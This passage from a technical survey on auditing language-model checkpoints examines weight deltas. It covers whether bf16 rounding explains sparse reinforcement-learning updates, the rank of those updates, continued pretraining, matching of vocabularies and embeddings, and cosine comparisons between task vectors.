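Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity to learning. They estimate that about 72 percent of the weights in their PRIME model were never updated, 8 percent changed but returned to their original values, and 20 percent made up the subnetwork that ended up different. But they inferred this from saved checkpoints, which don't show updates too small to change a stored weight. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, nearly every weight had a nonzero gradient.

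Changing the number format gives the clearest test of whether rounding causes the sparsity. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO for 150 steps and kept the weights in float32, essentially all of them changed. SFT of the same model in pure bf16 left 99 percent of the weights unchanged at a learning rate of 0.0000005 and 36 to 46 percent unchanged at 0.00005. Supervised training can therefore leave a sparser delta than reinforcement learning does. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adopts the three-gate account but also accepts that a nearly dense float32 update can become a bf16 delta that is about 99 percent sparse. Zhu and colleagues' finding that a higher learning rate removes most of the sparsity also points to rounding.

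A simple calculation shows how much sparsity rounding can produce by itself. Suppose the base weights and their changes are independent and Gaussian, and a change has to exceed about 1/360 of a weight to alter its bf16 value. Then

$$\text{share unchanged}\approx 1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(360\,\varepsilon)$$

The table compares this prediction with Shiromani's measurements of released models, each taken against the checkpoint before that stage:

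| Stage | Relative norm ε | Predicted unchanged | Measured unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, SFT | 0.162 | 1% | 1% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 0.00088 | 80% | 67% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, RLVR | 0.00108 | 76% | 61% |
| Olmo 3 7B, RLVR from the base on mathematics | 0.00127 | 73% | 58% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 0.00084 | 81% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.00085 | 81% | 48% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 0.00140 | 70% | 26% |

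In every DPO and RLVR stage, fewer weights stayed the same than the formula predicts. If training had concentrated the same total change on a random subset of weights, more weights would have stayed the same than predicted. The formula is crude because real matrices differ in scale, and a few large weights can dominate the norm. Still, small changes and rounding are enough to produce the observed sparsity without any selective learning.

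The result is also repeatable. Shiromani re-ran the OLMo 2 DPO stage twice from its SFT checkpoint, using the published recipe, float32 master weights and different data orders. After rounding to bf16, 47.8 and 47.9 percent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 47.9 percent in the released model. The sizes of the deltas agreed to within 1 percent.

Rounding may also explain much of the overlap between runs. A chance overlap of 0.43 implies that each run changed about 60 percent of the query weights, and the measured 0.58 implies that about 73 percent of the weights changed in one run also changed in another. But all five runs started from the same weights, and bf16 can record smaller changes to small weights than to large ones. If the changes are random and unrelated, this effect alone gives an overlap of about 0.55.

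The rotation test doesn't rule out this explanation. Rotating a matrix gives nearly every entry a new value, so the small weights end up in different positions. Rounding would then make weight changes appear in different positions than in the ordinary run, whether or not the pretrained structure steers learning. Comparing only weights of similar size, or repeating the experiment with float32 weights, would distinguish the two explanations.

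Rounding could also explain why reinforcement learning changes fewer principal weights than expected by chance. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need bigger changes to cross a rounding boundary. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, the overlap with changed weights fell further, as it would if rounding were the cause.

Direct measurements of sensitivity also conflict with the second gate. Shiromani's leverage scores, which use the same Fisher matrix as the first gate's formula, were far higher for RLVR deltas than for SFT deltas or random directions. Reinforcement learning evidently does change weights in directions that strongly affect the output, though it may avoid a matrix's largest singular directions.

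The preserved spectrum is also weak evidence, because a delta with an ε of 0.001 can't cause a drift of more than 0.1 percent, whatever its direction.

### Evidence for selective learning

Some experiments suggest that certain weights matter more than others in reinforcement learning. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) froze the A matrix of a LoRA adapter and trained only a small set of entries in B, chosen either at random or by how large and consistent their gradients were. With SFT, the choice usually made little difference. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training 10,000 random entries raised the GSM8K score only from 9.5 to 9.8 percent. Training 10,000 entries chosen by gradient raised it to 64.2 percent, slightly above the 62.8 percent for the full adapter.

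The contrast arises because gradients were more consistent in SFT than in GRPO. At the start of SFT, gradients from different steps pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.61 to 0.85 across three model sizes. For GRPO, the average was between −0.03 and 0.04, so most of the movement canceled and only entries with a consistent gradient made progress. The selected entries were mostly in the value, output and down projections. During GRPO they moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones, which is a real difference, but the other weights were far from untouched.

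Shiromani's float32 GRPO runs show a similarly mild preference for weights to which the output is sensitive. These weights received about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much of the squared change as they would by chance. Pure bf16 training can inflate this ratio. It rose to between 5 and 14 in SFT and DPO runs at the lowest learning rate, because only small weights could change. Shiromani also cites a 2026 follow-up by Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng that attributes the sparsity of RLVR updates to the sensitivity of individual weights. Anyone testing that explanation on bf16 files would need to separate the effect of sensitivity from that of bf16 precision.

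Zhu and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with some of its weights frozen. When they trained only the top half of the principal weights, the model's behavior moved away from the starting point more slowly than in full training. Training only non-principal and small weights, about 70 percent of the total, closely matched full training in both behavior and accuracy. This test doesn't fully separate the two explanations either, because the model computes with bf16 copies of its weights, and rounding would also slow a run that could change only large weights.

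Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO and PRIME training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better. Every weight matched the original model's to within a tolerance of 0.0001, and the researchers concluded that training the subnetwork recovers nearly the same model. But that tolerance is too loose to support the conclusion. The released Tülu 3 DPO stage has an ε of 0.00084, so weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 typically change by about 0.000017. At a tolerance of 0.0001, nearly all the weights would count as identical before and after DPO. The results at a tolerance of 0.00001 are more informative, with 94.0 percent of weights matching for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME.

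They also propose that weight changes are sparse mainly because the model is trained on text to which it already assigns high probability. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged in one case and 69.4 percent in another. DPO on unfamiliar data left only 6.8 to 7.7 percent unchanged.

One of those DPO results is doubtful. Mukherjee and colleagues report that 7.7 percent of Zephyr 7B's weights were unchanged, but Shiromani found that 26 percent exactly matched the SFT checkpoint its DPO stage started from. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted weights that matched within a tolerance, which can only increase the number of matches, so the two studies can't have compared the same pair of files. If Mukherjee and colleagues compared against the original Mistral base, their figure includes changes from the SFT stage. Familiar data may still lead to smaller changes,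 but a fair test would also need to keep the learning rate and number of steps the same.

### The rank of reinforcement learning updates

Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of every delta matrix in four reinforcement learning models and found averages between 99.2 and 99.8 percent of the maximum. They conclude that the changed weights, though few, span almost the whole space available to each matrix. But rounding alone can give a delta full rank, as it does with a merged LoRA, so the result doesn't show that the training itself used thousands of directions.

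Studies that measure energy instead of ordinary rank find more concentration. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the strongest direction accounts for a larger share of the delta after reinforcement learning than after SFT or distillation. It calls approximate low rank a general property of reinforcement learning that is "completely absent" in SFT and distillation. This overstates the contrast, since Altaf's SFT deltas also had a few directions well above the noise.

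*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the strongest direction's share of the energy rises early in RLVR and is higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. It also cites earlier work in which that direction alone recovered most of the trained model's performance. However, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that changes on the input side of the matrices are more complex and hard to capture with a low-rank approximation.

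A delta can have a few dominant directions even when the gradients are spread over many, because it is the sum of many steps, in which recurring directions build up and the rest largely cancel. Sehanobish and Lovering found that gradients were spread over more directions in GRPO than in SFT, with an effective rank of 21.8 versus 2.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) relies on the regular build-up of recurring directions to predict a model's later weights from the early part of a run.

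Rounding also adds to the long tail of weak directions. In the earlier example of a merged LoRA with an ε of 0.0015, rounding error made up about 45 percent of the stored energy. Most released reinforcement learning stages have a smaller ε. Such a delta can be nearly full rank and have mostly zero entries, even when a handful of directions produce its effect on the model.

### Why a base-to-chat comparison hides reinforcement learning

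Nearly all of the weight difference between a finished chat model and its pretrained base comes from SFT. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, ε is 0.162 for the SFT stage, 0.00088 for DPO and 0.00108 for RLVR. If the three changes are uncorrelated, DPO and RLVR together contribute about 0.007 percent of the energy in the total delta.

The sparsity also disappears when the final model is compared with the original base. DPO left 67 percent of Olmo's weights unchanged and RLVR left 61 percent, each measured against the checkpoint before that stage. But SFT had already changed 99 percent of the weights, so only about 1 percent should match the original base. Klear-Reasoner-8B similarly shares 69.5 percent of its weights with its SFT checkpoint, but that checkpoint shares only 0.6 percent with Qwen3-8B-Base.

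Isolating the weight changes from reinforcement learning requires subtracting the checkpoint saved immediately before that stage from the one saved after it. These intermediate checkpoints are public for Olmo and Tülu, but many companies release only a base and a finished model. For models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where reinforcement learning started directly from the base, subtracting the base weights from the finished model's is enough.

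The comparison also works when someone applies only reinforcement learning to a published instruct model, provided the auditor subtracts the instruct model and not its pretrained base. If the new checkpoint is in float32, the auditor should round it to bf16 before counting matches, because otherwise nearly every weight will differ. A match rate near zero after rounding would suggest an undisclosed SFT stage, an unusually high learning rate or the wrong starting checkpoint. A rate of 70 percent would be consistent with reinforcement learning alone but wouldn't confirm it, since gentle supervised fine-tuning can leave just as many weights unchanged.

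## Continued pretraining, domain adaptation and vocabulary extension

Continued pretraining can change a model's weights far more than instruction tuning or reinforcement learning does. But developers also use the term for runs so short that they change the weights less than ordinary instruction tuning does. An auditor needs the learning rate and the number of steps to know how large a weight change to expect.

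### Tokens, steps and learning rates

According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned its instruct models on about a million examples for two epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.000007 to 0.0000007. With batches of 128 examples, this would take about 15,600 steps. If the steps partly cancel, the formula from the section on optimizers gives a change of about 0.0005 per weight, or an ε of 0.027 for weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. Wang measured an ε of 0.015 for the 7B model.

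The formula tends to overestimate how far weights move. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) compared it with saved checkpoints from the pretraining of OpenCoder, a code model trained at a constant learning rate of 0.0003. Over 1,000 steps, the MLP matrices in one layer moved 0.51 to 0.67 times as far as the formula predicts. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the ratio was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late, evidently because later steps cancel out more.

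Continued pretraining still produces much larger deltas, because both the learning rate and the number of steps can be higher. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) adapted OLMoE to seven languages at a learning rate of 0.0001, with 8.4 million tokens per batch. Qwen2.5-Coder trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which would take about 656,000 steps at that batch size. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001, each weight would move by 0.081, or by 0.024 after multiplying by 0.30. Both figures are larger than a typical weight.

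At the other extreme, *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) describes "continual pretraining" of an 8B model for 125 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The formula gives an ε of at most about 0.006 for such a run. Measurements of other light runs are similar:

| Training | Amount of text | Relative norm ε |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, 28-layer model | not comparable | 0.005–0.006 |
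| Domain adaptation of OLMo and Falcon | 50 million tokens | at most 0.006 |
| Domain adaptation of Qwen3, high learning rate | 50 million tokens | 0.012 |
| The same Qwen3 run, continued | 500 million tokens | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.5 trillion tokens | 0.83 |

The first row comes from *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026). The next three come from *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) and cover one type of MLP matrix, averaged over the trained layers. That paper's method avoids backpropagating through the whole model, so a standard run might give somewhat different values. In the Qwen3 run, ten times as much text produced about four times the weight change. The factor would have been 3.2 if the steps had pointed in unrelated directions and 10 if they had all pointed in the same direction.

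### Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math

Wang compared four specialized Qwen2.5 models with the general base models of the same size. The cosines between the base and tuned matrices ranged from 0.526 to 0.752, while the 7B instruct model's was 0.9997. As noted earlier, some of the published ε values are too small for their cosines, probably because Wang used the symmetric ratio. The table extends this check to all four models, again assuming that the base and tuned matrices have equal norms.

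| Model | Mean cosine | Published ε | Expected, usual definition | Expected, symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-1.5B | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.769 | 0.385 |
| Coder-3B | 0.752 | 0.305 | 0.704 | 0.352 |
| Coder-7B | 0.637 | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.426 |
| Math-1.5B | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.974 | 0.487 |

The 7B value fits the usual definition, and the other three fit the symmetric one. Wang's experiment with reordered attention heads supports this interpretation. For one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Wang reports a cosine of 0.134 and a symmetric ratio of 0.653, close to the 0.658 that the symmetric formula gives for that cosine. The appendices repeat the rounded values for Coder-1.5B and Math-1.5B without explaining how Wang calculated them.

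Doubling the three symmetric values puts all four models on roughly the same scale, at 0.72, 0.61, 0.83 and 0.94. On that scale Math-1.5B changed the most, as its cosine also indicates. In the published figures, Coder-7B appears to have changed about twice as much as the others, so the cosines are safer to cite.

Even the cosines probably understate how much the large matrices changed. Wang weights all tensors equally, so two vectors of normalization gains make up a sixth of each Qwen2.5 layer's average. These vectors usually keep a cosine near 1. If they did in Coder-7B, the other ten tensors would have an average cosine of only 0.56.

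Wang describes Qwen2.5-Coder as "independently trained" in the abstract but correctly states in the body that its training started from a Qwen2.5 base. The cosines support the second statement. Two unrelated 1,536 × 1,536 matrices with zero-mean entries would almost always have a cosine within 0.002 of zero, so a value above 0.5 is overwhelming evidence of shared ancestry. A threshold of 0.99, chosen from instruct models, would wrongly reject shared ancestry for all four specialists. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two weight-based similarity scores also dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models.

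### Which checkpoint came first

The released base may not be the exact starting point for these models. Qwen2.5 uses rotary position encoding, which rotates query and key vectors by angles that depend on their position in the text. The base frequency controls how quickly those angles change. In the last stage of pretraining the general models, the Qwen team raised the base frequency from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and extended the context from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

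Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, describe the same increase, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, late in the Coder models' own training. They had already trained on 5.2 trillion tokens by then, and about 300 billion followed. Had they started from the released base, the setting would already have been 1,000,000. They may have reset it, but they more likely started from a checkpoint saved before the base's last stage. In that case,

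$$W_{\text{Coder}}-W_{\text{base}}=(W_{\text{Coder}}-W_{\text{start}})-(W_{\text{base}}-W_{\text{start}})$$

and the measured delta also contains the base model's final stage, with its sign reversed.

It is also unclear which Qwen2.5 checkpoint was used for the Math models. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that they started the earlier Qwen2-Math models from "intermediate checkpoints" of Qwen2. For Qwen2.5-Math they used Qwen2.5 base models and a similar setup, training on more than a trillion tokens with a context of 4,000. Their account shows that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is derived from Qwen2.5, though He and Cao took it to be separately pretrained.

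The base frequency is set in a model's configuration file, so subtracting the weights doesn't show whether it changed. An auditor should also compare the configuration files, particularly before interpreting changes in the query and key projections.

### Putting base layers back

Wang also gradually moved the layers of two specialist models back to their base weights and measured the loss on Wikipedia text, as in the experiment on instruct models described earlier. The loss is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

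| Model | Largest rise from moving one layer | Layers with a rise above 0.1 | Rise from moving all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-1.5B | 9.09 | 27 of 28 | 6.73 |
| Math-1.5B | 6.52 | 10 of 28 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.0062 | 0 of 28 | 0.00 |

The first layer caused the largest rise in both specialists. In Coder-1.5B, restoring it multiplied perplexity by nearly 9,000.

The last column doesn't establish Wang's conclusion that continued pretraining moves a model into a separate region of weight space. If all of Coder's weights had returned to their base values, the result would have been Qwen2.5-1.5B, a working language model whose perplexity on Wikipedia could not plausibly be 800 times Coder's. Wang describes moving only the layers, so the embeddings and output head probably kept their Coder values, which would make the end of the path a mix of base and Coder weights that had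 never been trained together.

Such hybrids can fail even when both original models work well. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compared French encoder models whose continued pretraining used different objectives. Copying the lower layers of one model into another gave worse representations than either original, because the upper layers had adapted to different lower ones. A proper test of Wang's claim would interpolate every tensor, including the embeddings, and use the same rotary setting at both endpoints.

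Restoring layers to their base weights after continued pretraining does not always raise perplexity much. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B on web text in 32 languages, for at most 50,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00005. They then restored six of its 34 layers at a time. Restoring layers 10–15 raised average perplexity on the training languages only from 7.20 to 7.55, or about 0.05 nats. Reading comprehension improved by 5.9 percentage points, recovering more than half of what the model had lost. Restoring the first six layers slightly improved both comprehension and translation, so replacing the first layer with its base version does not always ruin a model.

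The late layers were more sensitive. Restoring layers 27–32 lowered translation quality by 18.5 points on ChrF, a 0–100 score based on matching character sequences, but changed comprehension by only 0.4 points. The corpus had 25 billion tokens, less than 1/200 as many as Coder's, so the layers had less training in which to become incompatible with their base versions. An auditor could use the restoration test to judge how far a model has moved from its base, but a failed restoration doesn't show that the two models have different origins.

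### Unchanged layers in language models

Ahuja and Blevins also found that developers can get better results by leaving some layers unchanged. They trained a separate model for each of five language families, either training all the layers or freezing layers 10–15. Average comprehension was 71.1 percent with freezing, compared with 69.6 percent when all layers were trained and 69.9 percent for the base. Training every layer and then restoring those six to their base weights worked equally well. A model made either way has six layers identical to the base between layers that changed substantially. This could look like someone had combined parts of two models, which is what the restoration method does, but neither procedure is suspicious.

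Other developers train an even smaller part of the model. *ELO* (2026) detached the first and last layers of a model and trained only those on a mixture of 90 percent target-language text and 10 percent English. *Enemray* (2026), a project to adapt a model to the Arabic variety Hassaniya, used rank-16 LoRA in the first ten and last two of 42 layers during continued pretraining. It left the gate projections frozen at this stage, so the adapters changed 72 matrices. The later fine-tuning stage adapted all 294 attention and MLP matrices.

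Comparing the finished Hassaniya model with its base would therefore show some change in every layer. The query projection in layer 5 would contain updates from both stages, while the one in layer 20 would contain only those from the second. If the developers merged both adapters, the delta in layer 5 could have a higher rank than the one in layer 20. An auditor who didn't know there were two stages might mistake this for two different fine-tunes.

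### What the Tibetan study measured

The Tibetan model was first trained on 200,000 Tibetan texts at a learning rate of 0.00005, then fine-tuned on 50,000 examples for two epochs at 0.00001. Both stages used batches of 128. The first stage lowered perplexity on Tibetan from 2.98 to 1.61, and the second to 1.54.

*Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* reports that the embeddings and output head changed most in both continued pretraining and SFT, and interprets this as the model adjusting its representation of tokens to Tibetan. The gate projections changed next most, mainly in layers 21–23 for continued pretraining and 24–26 for SFT. The large changes in the embeddings and output head may largely reflect how the researchers counted and measured. The paper gives the model as both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, but its 435 components match Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers of 12 tensors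 and three others. In that model, the embeddings and output head are the same matrix, so the two largest changes were probably one change counted twice.

The embedding matrix is also very large, with about 311 million entries. Its unscaled norm of 28.6 after continued pretraining corresponds to a change of 0.0016 per weight. For the roughly 1,560 training steps, the formula for partly cancelling steps gives 0.0012, assuming that the learning rate followed a cosine curve to zero. The embeddings therefore changed only slightly more per weight than expected.

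The high ranking of the gate projections may not hold for other models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports larger relative changes in the down projections than in the gate and up projections. It also reports smaller changes in the value projections than in the query projections, the opposite of what *TopoTuner* found.

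The Tibetan study's most striking claim is that the changes from the two stages had a correlation of about 1.0 across components. The researchers conclude that SFT consolidated what the model had learned in continued pretraining. However, if they measured both sets of changes from the original base, the second set includes the first:

$$\Delta_{\text{base}\to\text{SFT}}=\Delta_{\text{base}\to\text{CPT}}+\Delta_{\text{CPT}\to\text{SFT}}$$

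where CPT is the checkpoint after continued pretraining. The SFT step was only about 16 percent as large as the first stage. A perpendicular step of that size makes the total delta just 1.2 percent longer, so the two lists of norms would be almost perfectly correlated whatever SFT had changed.

The published norms roughly indicate the direction of the SFT step relative to the first stage. The norms of the two stages would add if both pointed the same way, and their squares would add if they were perpendicular.

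| Norm across components | Base to CPT | CPT to SFT | Base to SFT if perpendicular | Base to SFT if aligned | Base to SFT, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.29 | 0.358 | 2.32 | 2.65 | 2.33 |
| Median | 0.891 | 0.152 | 0.904 | 1.043 | 0.907 |
| Maximum | 28.6 | 4.07 | 28.9 | 32.7 | 30.1 |

For the typical component, the measured value is close to what perpendicular changes would give, so SFT probably moved most matrices in a new direction relative to the first stage. If all three maxima belong to the embedding matrix, the two changes to that matrix had a cosine of about 0.3, which means SFT moved it partly in the same direction as the first stage.

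The small SFT delta isn't evidence of consolidation either. SFT used a fifth of the learning rate and half as many steps as continued pretraining, so its delta should be 0.14 times as large, and the measured ratio of the means is 0.16. Computing the cosine between the two consecutive deltas for each matrix would test for consolidation directly.

### Matching vocabularies

The Tibetan adaptation kept Qwen's vocabulary, which already covered Tibetan script. Other adaptations add tokens so that words in a new language or field are split into fewer pieces. Row 5,000 of the embedding matrix may then represent different tokens in the base and derived models, in which case subtracting the matrices row by row compares unrelated vectors.

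Suppose a base model has four tokens and two-dimensional embeddings, and its developer inserts the new token "dog" in the second position:

| Row | Base token | Base embedding | Derivative token | Derivative embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the | (0.50, 0.10) | the | (0.51, 0.10) |
| 1 | cat | (−0.20, 0.40) | dog | (0.05, 0.02) |
| 2 | sat | (0.30, −0.30) | cat | (−0.20, 0.41) |
| 3 | mat | (−0.10, −0.50) | sat | (0.30, −0.31) |
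| 4 | | | mat | (−0.10, −0.49) |

Subtracting the first four rows by position gives a delta norm of 1.08. The base norm is 0.95, so ε is 1.13, as if the developer had replaced the embeddings completely. Matching by token shows that each shared embedding moved by only 0.01. The delta norm is then 0.02, and the correct ε is 0.02/0.95 = 0.021, less than a fiftieth of the first result.

Developers usually add tokens at the end, which leaves the old rows in place, but merging two vocabularies or training a new tokenizer can reorder every row. A comparison script should match tokens across the two tokenizers by their exact strings, including any character that marks a preceding space. It should then compute ε and the cosine on the matched rows and list new and deleted tokens separately. *Spanner* (2026) measures how closely two models are related, even if their tokenizers differ. For pairs involving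 two models with small vocabularies, it likewise used only the shared tokens. On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.991.

An embedding matrix can have more rows than the vocabulary has tokens. Qwen2.5 has 151,665 tokens (151,643 regular and 22 control), but the embedding matrix of its 1.5B model has 151,936 rows. The other 271 rows are padding, which makes the matrix a convenient size for the hardware. A developer could assign new tokens to these rows without changing the matrix's shape, so two models whose matrices have the same shape may still have different vocabularies.

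Published vocabulary sizes can leave out tokens that a model uses. Hui and colleagues list 151,646 tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder, but its six markers for filling gaps in code and separating files have IDs from 151,659 to 151,664. A script that compared only the first 151,646 embedding rows would miss all six. These rows may have changed unusually much, since the markers appear constantly in code training and may have been rare in the base model's training data.

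The auditor also needs to know whether the input embeddings and output head share a matrix. In Qwen2.5, they do in the models up to 3B but not in the larger ones. If the matrices are separate, input embeddings for tokens absent from the new text can change only through weight decay, while in a shared matrix they also receive gradients from the output side. Training on the same Tibetan text could therefore change the embeddings of Russian words in the 3B model but leave them almost untouched in the 7B model. If a derivative has separate matrices but its base had a shared one, the script should compare both with the base's shared matrix.

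### Where new rows start

A new token has no base row, so its relative norm is undefined. Filling the missing base rows with zeros counts each new row's full length as change. With this method, adding 10,000 tokens with rows of ordinary length to Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256 gives an ε of 0.28, even if no old row changed.

The new rows can still show how the developer initialized them:

| Initialization | Row before training | Possible trace after training |
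|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Unrelated to every old row | Rare tokens keep nearly random rows of similar length |
| Average of all old rows | The same vector for every new token | New rows resemble one another |
| Average of the token's old pieces | A mixture of a few old rows | A high cosine with that mixture |
| Copy of a related token | Identical to one old row | Pairs of very similar rows |

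The third method uses the old tokenizer to initialize the embedding row of each new token. If the old tokenizer splits a new medical term into three pieces, the term's row starts as the average of the rows for those pieces. An auditor can recompute this average and compare it with the trained row. If the three rows are orthogonal and equally long, their average is only 58 percent as long as each of them, so a short row doesn't necessarily mean that the developer neglected to train it.

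Averaging all the old rows is particularly useful in the output head. The new token's score is then the average of the old scores s₁ to s_V, where V is the size of the old vocabulary. Because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials,

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{e^{\bar s}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}e^{s_j}+e^{\bar s}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{V+1}$$

One token added to Llama-3.1-8B has an initial probability of at most 0.0008 percent, so it barely changes the model's predictions. A random row doesn't guarantee this, because it gives the token a score near zero, which can be too high if most of the old scores are strongly negative.

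These traces last longer when the starting row is larger. The estimated movement in the Tibetan run is 0.0012 per weight. If that movement is unrelated to the starting row, a row with typical entries of 0.02 keeps a cosine of 0.998 with its starting value. If the average of all old rows has typical entries of only 0.002, the same movement lowers the cosine to 0.86. In a separate input matrix, new tokens that never appear in the training text keep their initial direction however long training lasts, so their rows are the best for identifying the method.

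## Task vectors and the similarity of different fine-tunes

Two deltas can have the same size and nearly the same spectrum while changing a model in unrelated ways. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on real preferences, and again after swapping half of the preference labels at random, which left no preference to learn. The stable ranks of the two deltas were 0.053 and 0.055 of the maximum, and their strongest directions held 5.8 and 5.7 percent of the energy. A comparison that used the signs of the changes told them apart.

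### Adding and subtracting fine-tunes

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treat the weight deltas of a whole model as one long vector, which they call a task vector:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\tau$$

Here θ is all the weights of a model, and the user chooses the scaling factor λ by testing on held-out data. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the direction opposite to fine-tuning. One can also add the task vectors of several fine-tunes to the same base model.

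The original evidence comes from old models. GPT-2 Large produced toxic text in 4.8 percent of samples, and in 57 percent after fine-tuning on toxic comments. Subtracting the task vector for that fine-tuning from the base model lowered toxic samples to 0.8 percent and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither the base model's toxicity nor its perplexity.

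To test addition, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, which matches images with text, on eight image classification tasks. Models built by adding two task vectors kept an average of 98.9 percent of the accuracy of the separate fine-tunes, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2 percent. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, which the researchers suggest is why they interfered so little. The most similar vectors came from related tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits and house numbers, or two kinds of satellite image classification. But *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) reports that addition can also work well with correlated vectors, so a successful merge doesn't show that the vectors were perpendicular.

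### The cosine between two deltas

An auditor compares two derivatives A and B of the same base by subtracting the base from each and computing the cosine between the deltas, Δ_A and Δ_B. Comparing the tuned weights directly would reveal almost nothing, because they share the base. If both models have an ε of 0.015 and perpendicular deltas, the cosine between their weights is still 0.9998. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found the same problem with four published lineage scores, which were all close to 1 for any models with a common base. The alignment of the models' leading subspaces varied more. It changed gradually with the amount of training data and more sharply between DPO, PPO and RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-rated answers.

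The cosine for a whole model is a weighted sum of the cosines for its matrices:

$$\cos(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)=\sum_l \frac{\|\Delta_{A,l}\|\,\|\Delta_{B,l}\|}{\|\Delta_A\|\,\|\Delta_B\|}\,\cos(\Delta_{A,l},\Delta_{B,l})$$

Matrices with large deltas dominate the overall cosine between two task vectors. If every weight in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B changes by the same typical amount, the MLP accounts for 81 percent of the weighting. Two fine-tunes with a cosine of 0.5 in attention and zero in the MLP would then have an overall cosine of only 0.1, so the cosines for individual layers and module types are worth reporting too.

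The cosine between two random vectors with d entries has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.00024 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 0.000012 for a model with 7 billion weights. Unrelated fine-tunes can have larger cosines than this, because a matrix's gradient is built from its inputs, and some directions are strong in those inputs whatever the text. If both runs changed a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix only along the same ten input directions, the standard deviation would be 1/√(4,096 × 10), or 0.005. Cosines with real fine-tunes on other data are therefore a fairer baseline than cosines between random vectors.

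### How similar repeated runs are

In Altaf's fine-tunes, deltas from different kinds of data had cosines of 0.001 to 0.006. The chance level for models of that size is about 0.00005, so even these runs had something in common. Two runs on different samples of Wikipedia articles, with different seeds, had a cosine of 0.08. That is far above the values for different data, but may seem low for a repeat of the same recipe.

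If each delta is the sum of a part that both runs share and an unrelated part, and the two deltas are equally long, their cosine is the fraction of the energy in the shared part. By this estimate, 8 percent of the energy came from the recipe and 92 percent from the seed and the sample. Averaging several reference deltas cancels some of the unrelated part. The average of eight runs should have a cosine of about 0.18 with a ninth, but adding more runs could not raise it above √0.08, or about 0.28.

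LoRA's random initialization can also lower the cosine. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares adapters that were trained to help a model predict brain activity and differ only in their random seed. Two of the deltas had a cosine of 0.026, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The paper attributes the low cosine to the matrix A, which starts with random values and changes little in training. If A didn't change and two runs received identical gradients, the cosine between their deltas would be about r/n, where r is the rank and n is the input width. For rank 16 and a width of 4,096, this is about 0.004.

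*Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) reports low cosines between the deltas of LoRA adapters trained for the same task in different languages, including English and German. The researchers had expected the deltas to be similar, and suggest that the amount of pretraining data in each language may be one cause. Initialization may also account for the result, because the cosines would have been low anyway if each adapter started from its own random A matrix.

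Shared training history makes deltas more similar. *ACLArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning in four domains, one after another. Measured from the original base, the delta after the search stage had cosines of about 0.57 with the deltas after the two later stages. Those later deltas include the changes from the search stage and everything before it. When each stage was instead measured from the checkpoint just before it, the cosines between the four deltas were all at most 0.004 in absolute value.

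### Dropping most of a delta

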